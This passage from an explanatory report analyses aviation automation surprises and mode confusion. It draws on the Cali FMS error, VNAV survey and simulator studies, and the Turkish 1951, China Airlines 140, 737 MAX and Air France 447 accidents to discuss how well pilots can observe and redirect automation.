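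Rozo lies about 31 nautical miles south-south-west of Tulua and Romeo about 132 nautical miles east-north-east, according to the coordinates in the recovered database. Entering the wrong letter therefore turned the path by some 120 degrees. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the dashed white line ran off the edge of the map to the east-north-east. American Airlines required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing such a change, but the crew did neither. Aeronautica Civil could not determine which pilot had made the entry, because the flight recorders did not store what pilots typed into the FMS.

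The automation worked correctly after the pilot executed the entry. The first officer's question at 21:38:49 was the right one, because the crew's plan no longer matched the flight, and the information to answer it was available. The captain read out a distance of 38 miles from the Cali beacon. Tulua is 43 miles from that beacon, so the crew, coming from the north, had already passed it. In the same call, the captain asked whether to go to Tulua. The map display did not help because it left out beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them.

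About forty seconds later, the captain had gone from asking where the aircraft was in relation to Tulua to asking why he could not get Tulua, and he offered to "put it in the box". The ground proximity warning sounded 35 seconds after he began talking about this. The area chart could have settled where the aircraft was, but there is no evidence that either pilot looked at it.

Aeronautica Civil explains this persistence fairly sympathetically. Confusion about an FMS usually clears up if the pilot keeps working with it. Training had also taught crews that the system either worked or failed completely, so difficulty with a working FMS suggested that the pilot had typed something wrong. Continuing to work on the FMS was therefore sensible, but it left nobody working out where the aircraft was.

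The first officer did think about geography again when he said he did not want Tulua and proposed heading for the extended centreline of the runway. This would have been safe on the original path, but after the aircraft had flown east for a minute, the direct line to the centreline crossed a ridge.

The crew had also kept an altitude target that depended on the route. They had been cleared to 5,000 feet for the published approach down the valley, but they kept descending after the lateral path changed. The aircraft was still above 10,000 feet when the first officer first asked where they were. Levelling off then would have kept it above the ridge it hit, which rises to about 9,000 feet, although higher ground nearby would still have been a danger. Neither pilot mentioned the descent. After the warning, they applied full power and raised the nose but left the speedbrakes extended. A preliminary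 study found that retracting the speedbrakes one second into the escape could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point of impact, and climbing.

The wrong letter caused the clearest break between loops. In the monitoring loop the crew chose Rozo, but in the regulating loop the FMS held Romeo. An earlier problem arose in the targeting loop when the crew accepted runway 19. This replaced the goal of the flight, so they had to redo every part of the plan below it, with a new chart, a new FMS approach, new altitudes and a faster descent. They had just under five minutes between the offer and the impact. Aeronautica Civil found no sign that either pilot reconsidered the decision, even after they had lost track of their position.

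### Why vertical navigation surprises crews

Unlike the entry at Cali, which was wrong when a pilot typed it, an entry in VNAV can be right when the crew make it and become wrong later. This can happen because the FMS and the panel store several targets for the same quantity and use different ones at different stages of the descent.

Sarter and Woods sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. They asked for detailed descriptions of occasions when the FMS had surprised the pilot. VNAV was the largest category, with more than 60 reports, compared with 28 about mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not visualise the path that VNAV had calculated, or could not anticipate what it would do to stay on it. Three of the problems that Sarter and Woods describe have much in common:

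| What the crew had done | Target that was out of date | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| Levelled off at 29,000 feet on a controller's instruction, instead of the planned 31,000 | Cruise altitude in the FMS | Flew past the displayed start of descent and slowed from 280 to 190 knots, then descended at 6,000 feet per minute and reached its maximum speed |
| Entered a slower cruise speed | Descent speed, on another page of the FMS | Accelerated at the start of the descent |
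| Programmed the descent correctly | Altitude in the panel window, still at cruise level | Stayed at cruise altitude and slowed down |

In each case, the pilots changed one stored target and assumed that the others would follow. The mismatch had no effect until the aircraft reached the point where it used the target they had not changed, and by then the crew had little reason to connect the surprise with an earlier action or omission. The crew in the top row worked out the cause only after passing the start of the descent. They could have noticed the missed descent by comparing the altitude with the flight plan, but to find the reason they had to search through pages of the FMS.

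Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered the basic procedures, and in the later sessions their mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together, including how VNAV chose its targets. Some pilots could describe what the autothrust did in a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

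Sarter and Woods then built a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around these difficulties. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time, 14 of them experienced on the 737-300 and six close to finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and the controller, and an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine jobs, such as changing the route or entering a crossing restriction. The harder tasks went much worse:

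- In a VNAV descent that follows a path, nine pilots knew how the automation controlled speed. In one that gives priority to speed, eight did.
- Asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 pilots left out disconnecting the autothrust, which would have pushed the levers forward again.
- Three pilots could name all three ways of leaving the approach mode once it had captured the path to the runway, and seven could not name any.

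On 11 occasions, the pilots also entered new targets but failed to engage a mode, and ten of these involved LNAV or VNAV. The plan in the FMS was correct in these cases, but the lower loops were not using it. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake.

Experience also changed how pilots used the automation. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, most of the experienced pilots reprogrammed VNAV because they felt they had time. Near the ground, most of them preferred the panel because it let them keep their heads up. The crew at Cali had far less time but kept typing entries into the flight management system.

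The study was small, and Sarter and Woods chose events that pilots were known to find difficult, so its failure rates can't be taken as rates for ordinary flights. Pilots also did badly on VNAV in a study by Mauro and colleagues, who blame calculations that pilots cannot see. Whether the aircraft can meet a restriction depends on its position, altitude and speed, and the FMS does not always warn pilots when it can't. The effects of a late runway change are also hard to see. If the old and new approaches share no waypoint ahead of the aircraft, the FMS may leave a gap in the route and hold the last heading.

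### How often surprises happen

About two thirds of the pilots in the 737 survey agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. Previous experience of highly automated aircraft seemed to help, as 42% of pilots who had it reported surprises, compared with 72% of those who did not. The figures are more than thirty years old, and only 15% of the pilots who received the questionnaire returned it. Those with experiences to report may have been more likely to reply.

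The same researchers later collected reports of automation surprises from Airbus A320 pilots, because the earlier studies had covered only the first generation of highly automated aircraft. The A320's automation can do more without pilot input. The researchers also asked these pilots how they monitored the automation, which the 737 questionnaire had not done.

Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots found an average of two mode confusion events per pilot per year, with VNAV the largest source, according to Avi-Go's news page *Automation Surprise*. For a pilot who makes 200 flights a year, that would be one event in every hundred flights. The average is second-hand, so it is weak evidence for the exact number, but VNAV also ranked first in the 737 survey.

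A survey can only count the mismatches that pilots noticed. A crew that misread the mode has nothing to report if the aircraft happened to do what they expected. Mode confusion is therefore probably more common than any questionnaire shows, while dangerous mode confusion is far less common. Avi-Go also cites a 2013 FAA report that found automation-related surprise in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents it reviewed. Those percentages come from flights that had already gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often surprises happen on other flights.

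### Complacent pilots or failed sensemaking

Researchers disagree about what kind of failure an automation surprise is. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two models. The first judges the individual pilot's thinking against a norm. It holds that the pilot trusted a reliable system too much and did not check it properly, a fault often called complacency, and the remedy is better monitoring. In the second, the sensemaking model, pilots make sense of a situation together, using displays, charts and procedures. A surprise is then a failure of the whole joint cognitive system, and the remedy may lie in the equipment or the training. Dekker prefers the sensemaking model, basing his case on an accident for which, he argues, no training, written guidance or likely experience could have prepared the crew.

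Cali provides evidence for both. The crew broke a rule that would have caught the error, and the dashed line was visible. American Airlines had warned its pilots that complacency was the greatest danger in Latin America. Its training had also used a similar accident, the 1992 crash near Kathmandu of a Thai Airways Airbus whose pilots were working on the FMS when they hit a mountain. Aeronautica Civil thought the Cali pilots had probably taken that course. But the chart and the database used different names for the same beacon, the software had removed Tulua from the route, and nobody had told the crew about the naming difference.

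Aeronautica Civil listed four probable causes, all failures by the crew. The software's deletion of waypoints and the inconsistent names appear only as contributing factors. That ranking follows the individual model, although much of the analysis behind it is about sensemaking. Complacency reasonably describes executing R without a check, but it fits the next three minutes badly, because the captain was working hard and kept trying to resolve the confusion. Watching the FMS more closely would not have helped him.

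Sometimes even a more careful pilot would clearly have lacked the information needed to avoid the surprise. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes an annunciator that showed the same label whether the autopilot was flying towards the selected altitude or away from it, so even a pilot who read it correctly could not tell which. Other cases are less clear. When Sarter and Woods switched off the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indications had vanished. The pilots may have been inattentive, or a missing symbol may be a poor way to announce a failure.

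The surveys and simulator results rule out the version of the complacency account in which a few careless pilots cause the trouble. When 16 of 20 pilots leave out the same step, the explanation has to be something they share, such as their training or the design of the system. Pilots also seem unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. Most of the pilots questioned by Mauro and colleagues could not explain the VNAV incident, yet only eight said they knew little about automation.

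Field surveys, including de Boer and Dekker's 2017 survey, cannot settle the rest of the dispute because they depend on what pilots noticed and remember. A pilot who missed a change on the annunciator can't reliably report whether he failed to look or looked and did not understand. Both models also predict that VNAV will cause the most surprises, one because pilots leave it alone for long periods and the other because its workings are hidden. An experiment could distinguish the models by recording where pilots look in the minute before a surprise, or by giving similar pilots different displays for the same descent.

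## Automation that acts on false data or against the pilots

The VNAV surprises and the wrong turn near Cali began with something a pilot had entered or left out. Automation can also endanger an aircraft when every target is right, because a feedback loop also depends on measurements, which can be false.

Suppose a control loop has the target *r* and its sensor reads too high by *b*. The loop moves the controls until the reading equals *r*, so the true value settles at *r − b*. For example, an autopilot set to hold 2,000 feet with an altimeter that reads 300 feet too high will hold 1,700 feet, and a display that uses the same altimeter will show 2,000.

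That error is at least no larger than the sensor's. False data can do more damage when they trigger a rule that starts an action at a threshold. A reading slightly past the threshold has the same effect as one that is wildly wrong, and the action can be far larger than the error. A false reading triggered such a rule at Amsterdam in 2009 and in both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The severity of the harm depends partly on the automation's authority, meaning what it may do to the aircraft without a further command and how strongly. It also depends on what the automation reports to the pilots. If it reports little, they first notice effects such as a slowing aircraft or a heavy control column, and have to work out the cause while flying.

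### Turkish Airlines 1951: idle thrust on the approach

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes the sequence of events almost second by second.

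The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the reflection of a radio signal. Each one labels its readings as usable or unusable before passing them to other systems. During the approach, the left altimeter reported a height of −8 feet and labelled it usable. The reading on the ground is normally between −2 and −6 feet, so no aircraft can be at −8, but the altimeter's range extended down to −20 feet and nothing rejected the value.

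The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which used the right altimeter, and that altimeter was working. The autothrust took its height from the left altimeter whichever pilot was flying, and would switch to the right one only if the left one flagged its own data as faulty. The Dutch Safety Board says this was carried over from the original 737, whose design gave priority to the captain's instruments. The thrust and pitch control loops therefore used different heights.

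The autothrust's "retard flare" mode closes the thrust levers just before touchdown. It engages when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrust is in a speed mode, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor capturing one. At Amsterdam, the aircraft actually met every condition except the first. It met the last when the crew left 2,000 feet in vertical speed mode.

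| Local time | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 to 10:24:23 | 175, falling to 168 | Aircraft joins the runway centreline at 2,000 feet; crew select vertical speed mode; annunciator changes to RETARD and the thrust levers close |
| 10:24:46 | 169 | Autopilot captures the glide path at about 1,300 feet |
| 10:25:10 | 158 | Crew select landing flaps at about 900 feet, then a speed of 144 knots |
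| 10:25:23 | 144 | Speed falls through the selected value at about 750 feet |
| About 10:25:38 | 126 | Box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 107 | Control column shakes to warn of a stall at 460 feet; first officer pushes the thrust levers forward, autothrust pulls them back to idle, and the captain takes over |
| 10:25:50 | | One of the pilots disconnects the autothrust, with the levers still at idle |
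| 10:25:56 | | Levers go fully forward, but the aircraft has already stalled |
| 10:26:02 | | Recording ends |

With the engines idling for a touchdown, the autopilot could stay on the glide path only by raising the nose. Lift varies with the square of airspeed, so at 107 knots a wing needs a lift coefficient (144/107)², or about 1.8, times as high as at 144 knots to support the same weight. The autopilot achieved this by increasing the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, until the wing was close to its limit. Both loops worked as designed for the heights they received, and because the autopilot held the glide path accurately, anyone checking the path would not have seen from it that the aircraft was losing speed.

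The approach also made the fault harder to notice. A controller had turned the aircraft onto the centreline about 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, which left it some 170 feet above the glide path. The crew had to descend steeply and slow down at the same time, and idle thrust is normal in that situation. The Dutch Safety Board counts about 100 seconds from leaving 2,000 feet to the stall warning, and finds that for the first 75 of them the aircraft was doing what the crew wanted. The thrust levers should then have moved forward to hold 144 knots, and the crew had to notice that they hadn't, which is much harder than noticing a change.

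The last 25 seconds are harder to explain, and the Board says it isn't clear why nobody saw the speed falling. The pilots were working through the landing checklist, which was late because of the steep descent, and the captain was also teaching the first officer. The safety pilot, a third pilot on board to catch what the other two missed, was passing a message to the cabin crew. The airline's rules required the captain to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because the flaps, thrust and checklist were not yet in order. Dekker contrasts two models of surprise. The sensemaking model explains the first 75 seconds well, but most of the evidence for the individual model comes from the last 25.

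The crew had identified the faulty sensor. The −8 feet reading had set off several false landing gear warnings on the way down, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". About 70 seconds before the stall warning, the safety pilot said that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. But no manual or course for 737 pilots explained that the autothrust depended on the left altimeter. If anything, their documentation suggested that a fault on the left would not matter with the right autopilot engaged.

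The crew evidently also thought the autothrust was holding their speed while the annunciator showed RETARD, so this surprise included mode confusion. A measurement triggered the mode change at Amsterdam, whereas the pilot at San Francisco had triggered it by moving the levers.

### China Airlines 140: the elevator against the stabiliser

At Nagoya the sensor data was correct, but the pilot's and the autopilot's control inputs opposed each other, the pilot's through the elevator and the autopilot's through the horizontal stabilizer.

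An airliner's horizontal tail has two movable parts. The elevators are hinged surfaces at the back edge that move when the pilot pushes or pulls the control column. The stabiliser is the large surface in front of them, which tilts as a whole. Tilting it is called trimming and is usually done to relieve the elevators of a steady load. The stabiliser moves slowly but has more effect, so the elevators cannot indefinitely counteract a stabiliser trimmed the other way.

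On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,000 feet, according to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he accidentally triggered the go-around switches on the thrust levers. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), reconstructs the rest as follows:

1. Thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above the glide path.
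2. The crew engaged the autopilots, with go-around mode still active. The autopilots' goal was now to climb.
3. The first officer kept pushing the column forward, on the captain's instructions, to get back down to the glide path. The column resisted strongly.
4. The autopilot moved the stabiliser nose-up to make up for the push, until it reached its limit.
5. The crew continued the approach without realising how far out of trim the aircraft was.
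6. The angle of attack grew, and an automatic protection called alpha floor added thrust, which pitched the nose up further.
7. The captain took over and decided to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed.

Only seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to a letter from the NTSB (1994) to the FAA.

In step 4, the autopilot worked as designed. A pilot could override it by pushing on the column, but this did not disconnect it or stop it from trimming. Its control law responded to the first officer's push as it would to any other disturbance that kept the aircraft from climbing. The longer he pushed, the further the stabiliser moved against him. For a time his push and the stabiliser's movement largely cancelled out, so the flight path looked acceptable while he used up the control he had left.

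In ECOM, the targeting loop sets goals for the loops below it. Here, an accidental touch on a lever that pilots use for tracking changed the autopilot's goal from landing to climbing, while the pilots' goal was still to land. The monitoring and regulating loops, which lie between targeting and tracking, had no part in the change. The crew tried to return to the glide path, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that they did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what overriding the autopilot would do. Mode confusion was part of the accident, but it would have been far less dangerous if pushing the column had disconnected the autopilot.

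Airbus had already designed that change, a modification that would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had classed it as recommended, and China Airlines had not fitted it to this aircraft. Airbus made it mandatory in December 1994, eight months after the accident. The Commission's twelve causal factors also include the lack of any direct warning that the stabiliser was going out of trim. The NTSB asked for an alert whenever the stabiliser moved, whatever had commanded the movement, but only for the A300 and the A310.

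### The 737 MAX: a loop unknown to the pilots

In both 737 MAX accidents, the automation acted on a false measurement, as at Amsterdam, and moved the stabiliser against the pilots' inputs, as at Nagoya. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, together killing 346 people. Sidney Dekker and David Woods analyse both accidents in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024).

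Boeing had added the maneuvering characteristics augmentation system (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to bring the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too far while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. When the reading entered the trigger range, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down. It could stop after ten seconds, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still in that range. A sensor stuck at a high value therefore kept triggering nose-down commands on an aircraft whose attitude was normal.

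Dekker and Woods write that MCAS could use the stabiliser to produce twice the effect of any elevator movement by the pilot, in the opposite direction. It also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots could move it back with the electric trim switches on their control columns. Soon after a crew had dealt with one nose-down movement, they faced another.

To oppose a control loop deliberately, a pilot has to know that it exists, what starts it and how to switch it off. Boeing's manuals and training had not described MCAS by name, so the Lion Air crew knew none of this. They could feel the nose going down and see the trim wheel turning, but from this they could tell only that the trim was running. The tracking task of keeping the nose up took more and more of their effort. To get out of it, they had to act in the regulating loop by taking control of the stabiliser away from whatever was moving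 it, but they had no information to identify what that was.

This was an automation surprise but not strictly mode confusion, because the Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS and so could not have held any belief about its state. Pilots did not select MCAS as a mode, and the annunciator had no entry for it, so even a crew who read the annunciator correctly would have been just as surprised.

By the time of the Ethiopian accident, Boeing had issued a procedure that told pilots to switch off the electric trim, which also cut off MCAS, and to turn the stabiliser by hand with the trim wheel. According to Dekker and Woods, this failed because MCAS had put the aircraft into such a fast dive that air loads on the tail prevented the pilots from turning the wheel. The only remaining way to move the stabiliser was to switch the electric trim back on. That reactivated MCAS, which began pushing the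 nose down again. The second crew's problem was therefore mostly one of authority, because disconnecting the automation also removed their only effective means of undoing what it had done.

### Wrong, strong and silent

Dekker and Woods treat the MAX accidents as examples of a general risk. They start from a 1950 warning about literal-minded machines by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the real situation, so when the two differ, it does what is right for the model and wrong for the situation. MCAS responded correctly for a model in which the aircraft was pitching up, and the Amsterdam autothrust for one in which the aircraft was about to touch down.

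A literal-minded machine is dangerous to the degree that it is strong, silent and hard to direct. "Strong" refers to its authority. Pilots delegate some of this authority when they engage a mode, but the manufacturer and the industry delegate authority for protective functions long before the flight. "Silent" means that the machine has low observability, so its supervisors cannot easily see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener posed similar questions in 1989. "Hard to direct" means that the machine has low redirectability, so its supervisors cannot easily change what it is doing without taking over completely.

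| Accident | What the crew could observe | What hid the reason | What it took to redirect the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish 1951 | RETARD on the annunciator; thrust levers staying at idle | No manual linked the left altimeter to the autothrust | Disconnecting the autothrust, pressing the go-around switch, or holding the levers forward by hand |
| China Airlines 140 | Go-around mode; strong resistance in the column | No alert for the moving stabiliser; unclear description of overriding in the manual | Disconnecting the autopilot or leaving go-around mode; pushing the column made matters worse |
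| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 | Repeated nose-down movements; trim wheel turning | Manuals left out MCAS before the first accident | Switching off the electric trim early, before the aircraft was too fast to trim by hand |

The three accidents differ in how far observability and redirectability failed. At Amsterdam, any of three simple actions would have redirected the autothrust, but the change was hard to observe. The one word that announced it was on a display that pilots often don't look at, and no display showed the reason for it. At Nagoya, the crew felt that something was resisting them, but their natural response, pushing harder, was the wrong one, so redirectability was the larger problem. A better display alone would have helped far more at Amsterdam than on the Ethiopian flight.

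The idea that automation should be a partner whose actions others can follow is older than the MAX. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and colleagues, 2013) argues that a "team player", whether human or machine, has to let others observe, understand and predict what it does. The paper separates a machine's self-sufficiency, its ability to cope by itself, from its self-directedness, its freedom to act without outside control. It uses the term over-trust for cases where a machine has much freedom but too little ability. MCAS fits this closely, because it could repeatedly command the stabiliser but could not check the one reading it acted on.

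Dekker and Woods also object to how engineers draw the boundary of a system. In their account, Boeing's engineers regarded only the control software as MCAS and treated the sensor, its reliability, the alerts and the pilots' means of supervision as outside it. This made it possible to claim afterwards that "the automation" had not failed. The claim makes little sense if the unit of analysis is the joint cognitive system, because the software, the sensor and the crew were controlling the same stabiliser. Dekker and Woods propose that everyone who deploys such automation treat its misbehavior as a top-level failure mode in risk analysis, testing and assurance.

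### Would redundant sensors have been enough?

A sceptical engineer could argue that these were ordinary design faults. Designers have known for decades that an important function should never depend on one sensor, and a function that compares two sensors and shuts down when they disagree would have prevented both MAX accidents. On this view, preventing such accidents requires better use of old rules, without a new theory of supervision. Dekker and Woods reject this argument because it deals with each accident separately while similar ones keep happening.

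The reply is strong for the MAX, where no theory was needed to see the weaknesses in MCAS. Its designers had a second angle of attack sensor available. The aircraft could do without MCAS for the rest of a flight, so shutting it down would have done little harm. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and company test pilots dismissed the concern. The alert that the two sensors disagreed was inoperable on 80% of the fleet.

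The aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam had two altimeters, and the first officer's display showed the correct height throughout. From 2006, Boeing fitted new 737s with autothrust software that engaged the retard mode only if the two heights were within 20 feet of each other. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had autothrust from a different supplier and could not use this software. Tests for the Dutch Safety Board found that the comparison did not always prevent the unwanted mode. Some versions also engaged the mode on heights that the altimeter had labelled as unusable, contrary to their design. Redundant sensors clearly reduce the risk, but the software that compares them can also be wrong.

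Extra sensors would have made no difference at Nagoya. The broader version of the reply still applies, since the Airbus modification was conventional engineering and would probably have prevented the accident. But the modification fixed this "ordinary fault" by improving the pilots' ability to redirect the automation, which is the kind of design Dekker and Woods ask for.

The reasoning that left these faults in place is stronger evidence against treating them as isolated. In 2004, a Boeing safety board reviewed two flights on which a false height had put the autothrust into the retard mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. After the Amsterdam accident, Boeing declined to write an in-flight checklist for the fault, partly because crews must be able to readily identify a failure to use a checklist,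 and this one produced no alert. Boeing thus relied on pilots to intervene but gave them no procedure for the fault. Boeing also did not consider MCAS safety-critical, which Dekker and Woods say is why relying on one sensor seemed reasonable.

The safeguard also concealed how often the fault occurred. The accident aircraft's flight data recorder covered its nine previous flights, and on two of them a false height reading had put the autothrust into retard mode. Both crews handled the problem but did not report it, because it did not recur on the way home or on the ground. For 2008, Boeing received two reports of such events from a fleet that flew almost eight million hours. A longer record of the same aircraft showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights, or one every 23 hours by the Dutch Safety Board's calculation, which assumes three hours a flight. This aircraft may have been unusually prone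 to the fault, but risk estimates based on pilots' reports will be too low whenever pilots recover from faults without reporting them.

Those two uneventful flights also weaken Dekker and Woods's argument. They call the risk inescapable and out of control, but they rely on two accidents and a list of others, and they don't estimate how often crews catch misbehaving automation. On the accident aircraft, crews caught it two out of three times. Their paper also refers to other work for how to build automation that supervisors can observe and redirect. It makes a good case for examining supervision in every safety analysis, but a weaker one for how large the risk is.

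Redundancy and supervision are harder to separate than either side suggests. When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't identify which. A third sensor allows a vote, unless the same cause affects several at once. If the vote fails, the automation can either continue with doubtful data or stop and return the task to the pilots. MCAS could have stopped with almost no adverse effect on the flight. But when an autopilot stops in cruise, a pilot must immediately fly by hand, as happened on Air France 447 after ice disrupted its airspeed measurements.

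## Air France 447 and the sudden return of control to the pilots

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May to 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The airspeed measurements stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected instead of acting on them. MCAS should also have disconnected when its sensor readings disagreed. Two co-pilots took over by hand while the captain was resting, and within about a minute the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

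The main account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents. The BEA had to wait almost two years for the flight recorders, which lay on the seabed at a depth of 3,900 metres.

### How ice disconnected the autopilot

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. The faster the aircraft flies, the more the pressure inside the tube exceeds that of the surrounding air. Each of the A330's three probes has an electric heater, but a cloud with enough ice crystals can fill a tube faster than the heater clears it. The pressure in the tube then drops towards that of the surrounding air, and the calculated speed drops with it. These blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

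On this flight, ice disturbed all three probes within about four seconds, so comparing their readings could not produce a reliable value. The computers that run the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director need at least two sets of air data that agree. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 Coordinated Universal Time, and the autothrust followed about five seconds later. The flight director bars also disappeared from each pilot's main display. These bars show how to move the nose and wings to follow the selected modes, and a pilot can follow them by hand.

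The flight controls changed as well. On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft cannot stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers reject too much of their data, they switch to a reduced set of rules called alternate law. On Air France 447, a sudden drop in measured speed triggered the switch. The version of alternate law that took over did not limit the angle of attack and only warned of a stall, with a synthetic voice calling "stall" and a sound like a cricket.

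An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack grows so large that the wing loses much of its lift and produces far more drag. This can happen with the nose well above the horizon. When the recording ended, the nose pointed 16 degrees up, the ground speed was 107 knots, and the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots. Its path therefore sloped down at about 45 degrees, and its angle of attack was roughly 60 degrees, ignoring the wind.

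In alternate law, the stick also worked differently on its two axes. Moving it sideways now moved the control surfaces on the wings directly, instead of setting a rate of roll as in normal law. Moving it forward or back still commanded a load factor (roughly, how sharply the aircraft curves up or down), and the computers still worked out how to produce it. The pilot therefore got back all of the tracking loop in roll but only part of it in pitch.

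### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left for his rest just before 02:02. The co-pilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 hours, remained the pilot flying. The other co-pilot took the captain's seat and became the pilot monitoring. He had 6,547 hours, including 4,479 on the type, more than twice as many on the type as the captain.

The aircraft was entering a belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying had suggested several times that they climb out of the cloud, but the air was too warm for the climb he wanted. At about 02:08 the crew turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and reduced speed slightly.

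| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up; control law changes to alternate |
| 02:10:10 to 02:10:13 | Stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 02:10:16 | Pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds, then reads out the change to alternate law |
| 02:10:26 | Flight director bars are back, now in vertical speed mode |
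| 02:10:36 | Speed on the left display becomes valid again, at 223 knots; aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 02:10:51 | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling |
| About 02:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots; aircraft is close to its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| 02:11:37 | Pilot monitoring takes control; pilot flying takes it back almost at once, without saying so |
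| 02:11:42 | Captain returns; aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 02:11:45 | Measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| 02:12:02 | Both pilots say they have no valid displays; about 15 seconds later the nose comes down and the warning returns |
| About 02:13:47 | Both pilots move their sticks at the same time |
| 02:14:17 | Ground proximity warning sounds |
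| 02:14:28 | Recording ends |

The speed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and it was right again 15 seconds before the long stall warning began. The pilot flying caused the climb with his stick movements, not the ice or the turbulence. When BEA simulated the flight without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually, but its pitch and height hardly changed.

That climb slowed the aircraft. At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, an A330 moves through the air at about 461 knots, or 778 feet per second. If thrust exactly balances drag, an aircraft that starts at speed *v* and climbs a height *h* ends up at √(*v*² − 2*gh*). After a 3,000-foot climb, its speed is √(778² − 2 × 32.2 × 3,000), or about 642 feet per second (380 knots). At a speed 18% lower, the wing needs about one and a half times the lift coefficient to support the same weight, and more still because the air is thinner. In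 cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning.

Thrust was also too low to balance drag. The autothrust had just reduced it to slow the aircraft to the speed the crew had selected, and when the autothrust disconnected, thrust stayed at the reduced setting. The engines were turning at 84% of their rated speed, but level flight needed 95%.

### Which loops kept running

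The BEA organizes its analysis by phase of flight and by what designers and regulators expected of a crew in each phase. This section's assignment of events to ECOM's four loops is an interpretation of the BEA's facts, not one of its findings.

| Loop | Before the disconnection | In the minute after it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Autopilot held pitch and roll; autothrust held speed | Pilot flying controlled pitch and roll, with computers still helping in pitch; thrust stayed frozen for about 13 seconds until he moved the levers |
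| Regulating | Automation worked out the pitch and thrust for the altitude and speed the crew had selected | Nobody chose a pitch attitude and a thrust to hold |
| Monitoring | Both pilots planned a way through the storms | Pilot monitoring read failure messages, and watched the flight path for about 12 seconds |
| Targeting | Cross the storm belt, higher up if possible | Neither pilot stated a goal for the flight path; pilot monitoring concentrated on getting the captain back |

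The pilot flying took over the tracking loop quickly, announcing that he had the controls almost as soon as the warning sounded, and his colleague acknowledged it. He focused first on roll. A gust had tipped the aircraft to the right as the autopilot disconnected, and he moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost from stop to stop. The stick no longer controlled roll in the way he was used to.

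The more serious breakdown was one control loop higher, in setting the target for tracking. The automation had been supplying that target. After it disconnected, a pilot had to choose one, such as keeping the nose at the 2.5 degrees it had held in cruise. Neither pilot named a figure, and BEA could not determine what pitch the pilot flying was aiming for.

Airbus and Air France had a procedure for this situation. If the displayed speeds are unreliable and the flight is in danger, the crew switch off the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight directors, and set a pitch attitude and a thrust from memory. They then look up more exact values in a table. An aircraft with the right attitude and thrust will settle at a safe speed without anyone measuring it. In the control model, the procedure replaces feedback in the regulating loop with feedforward.

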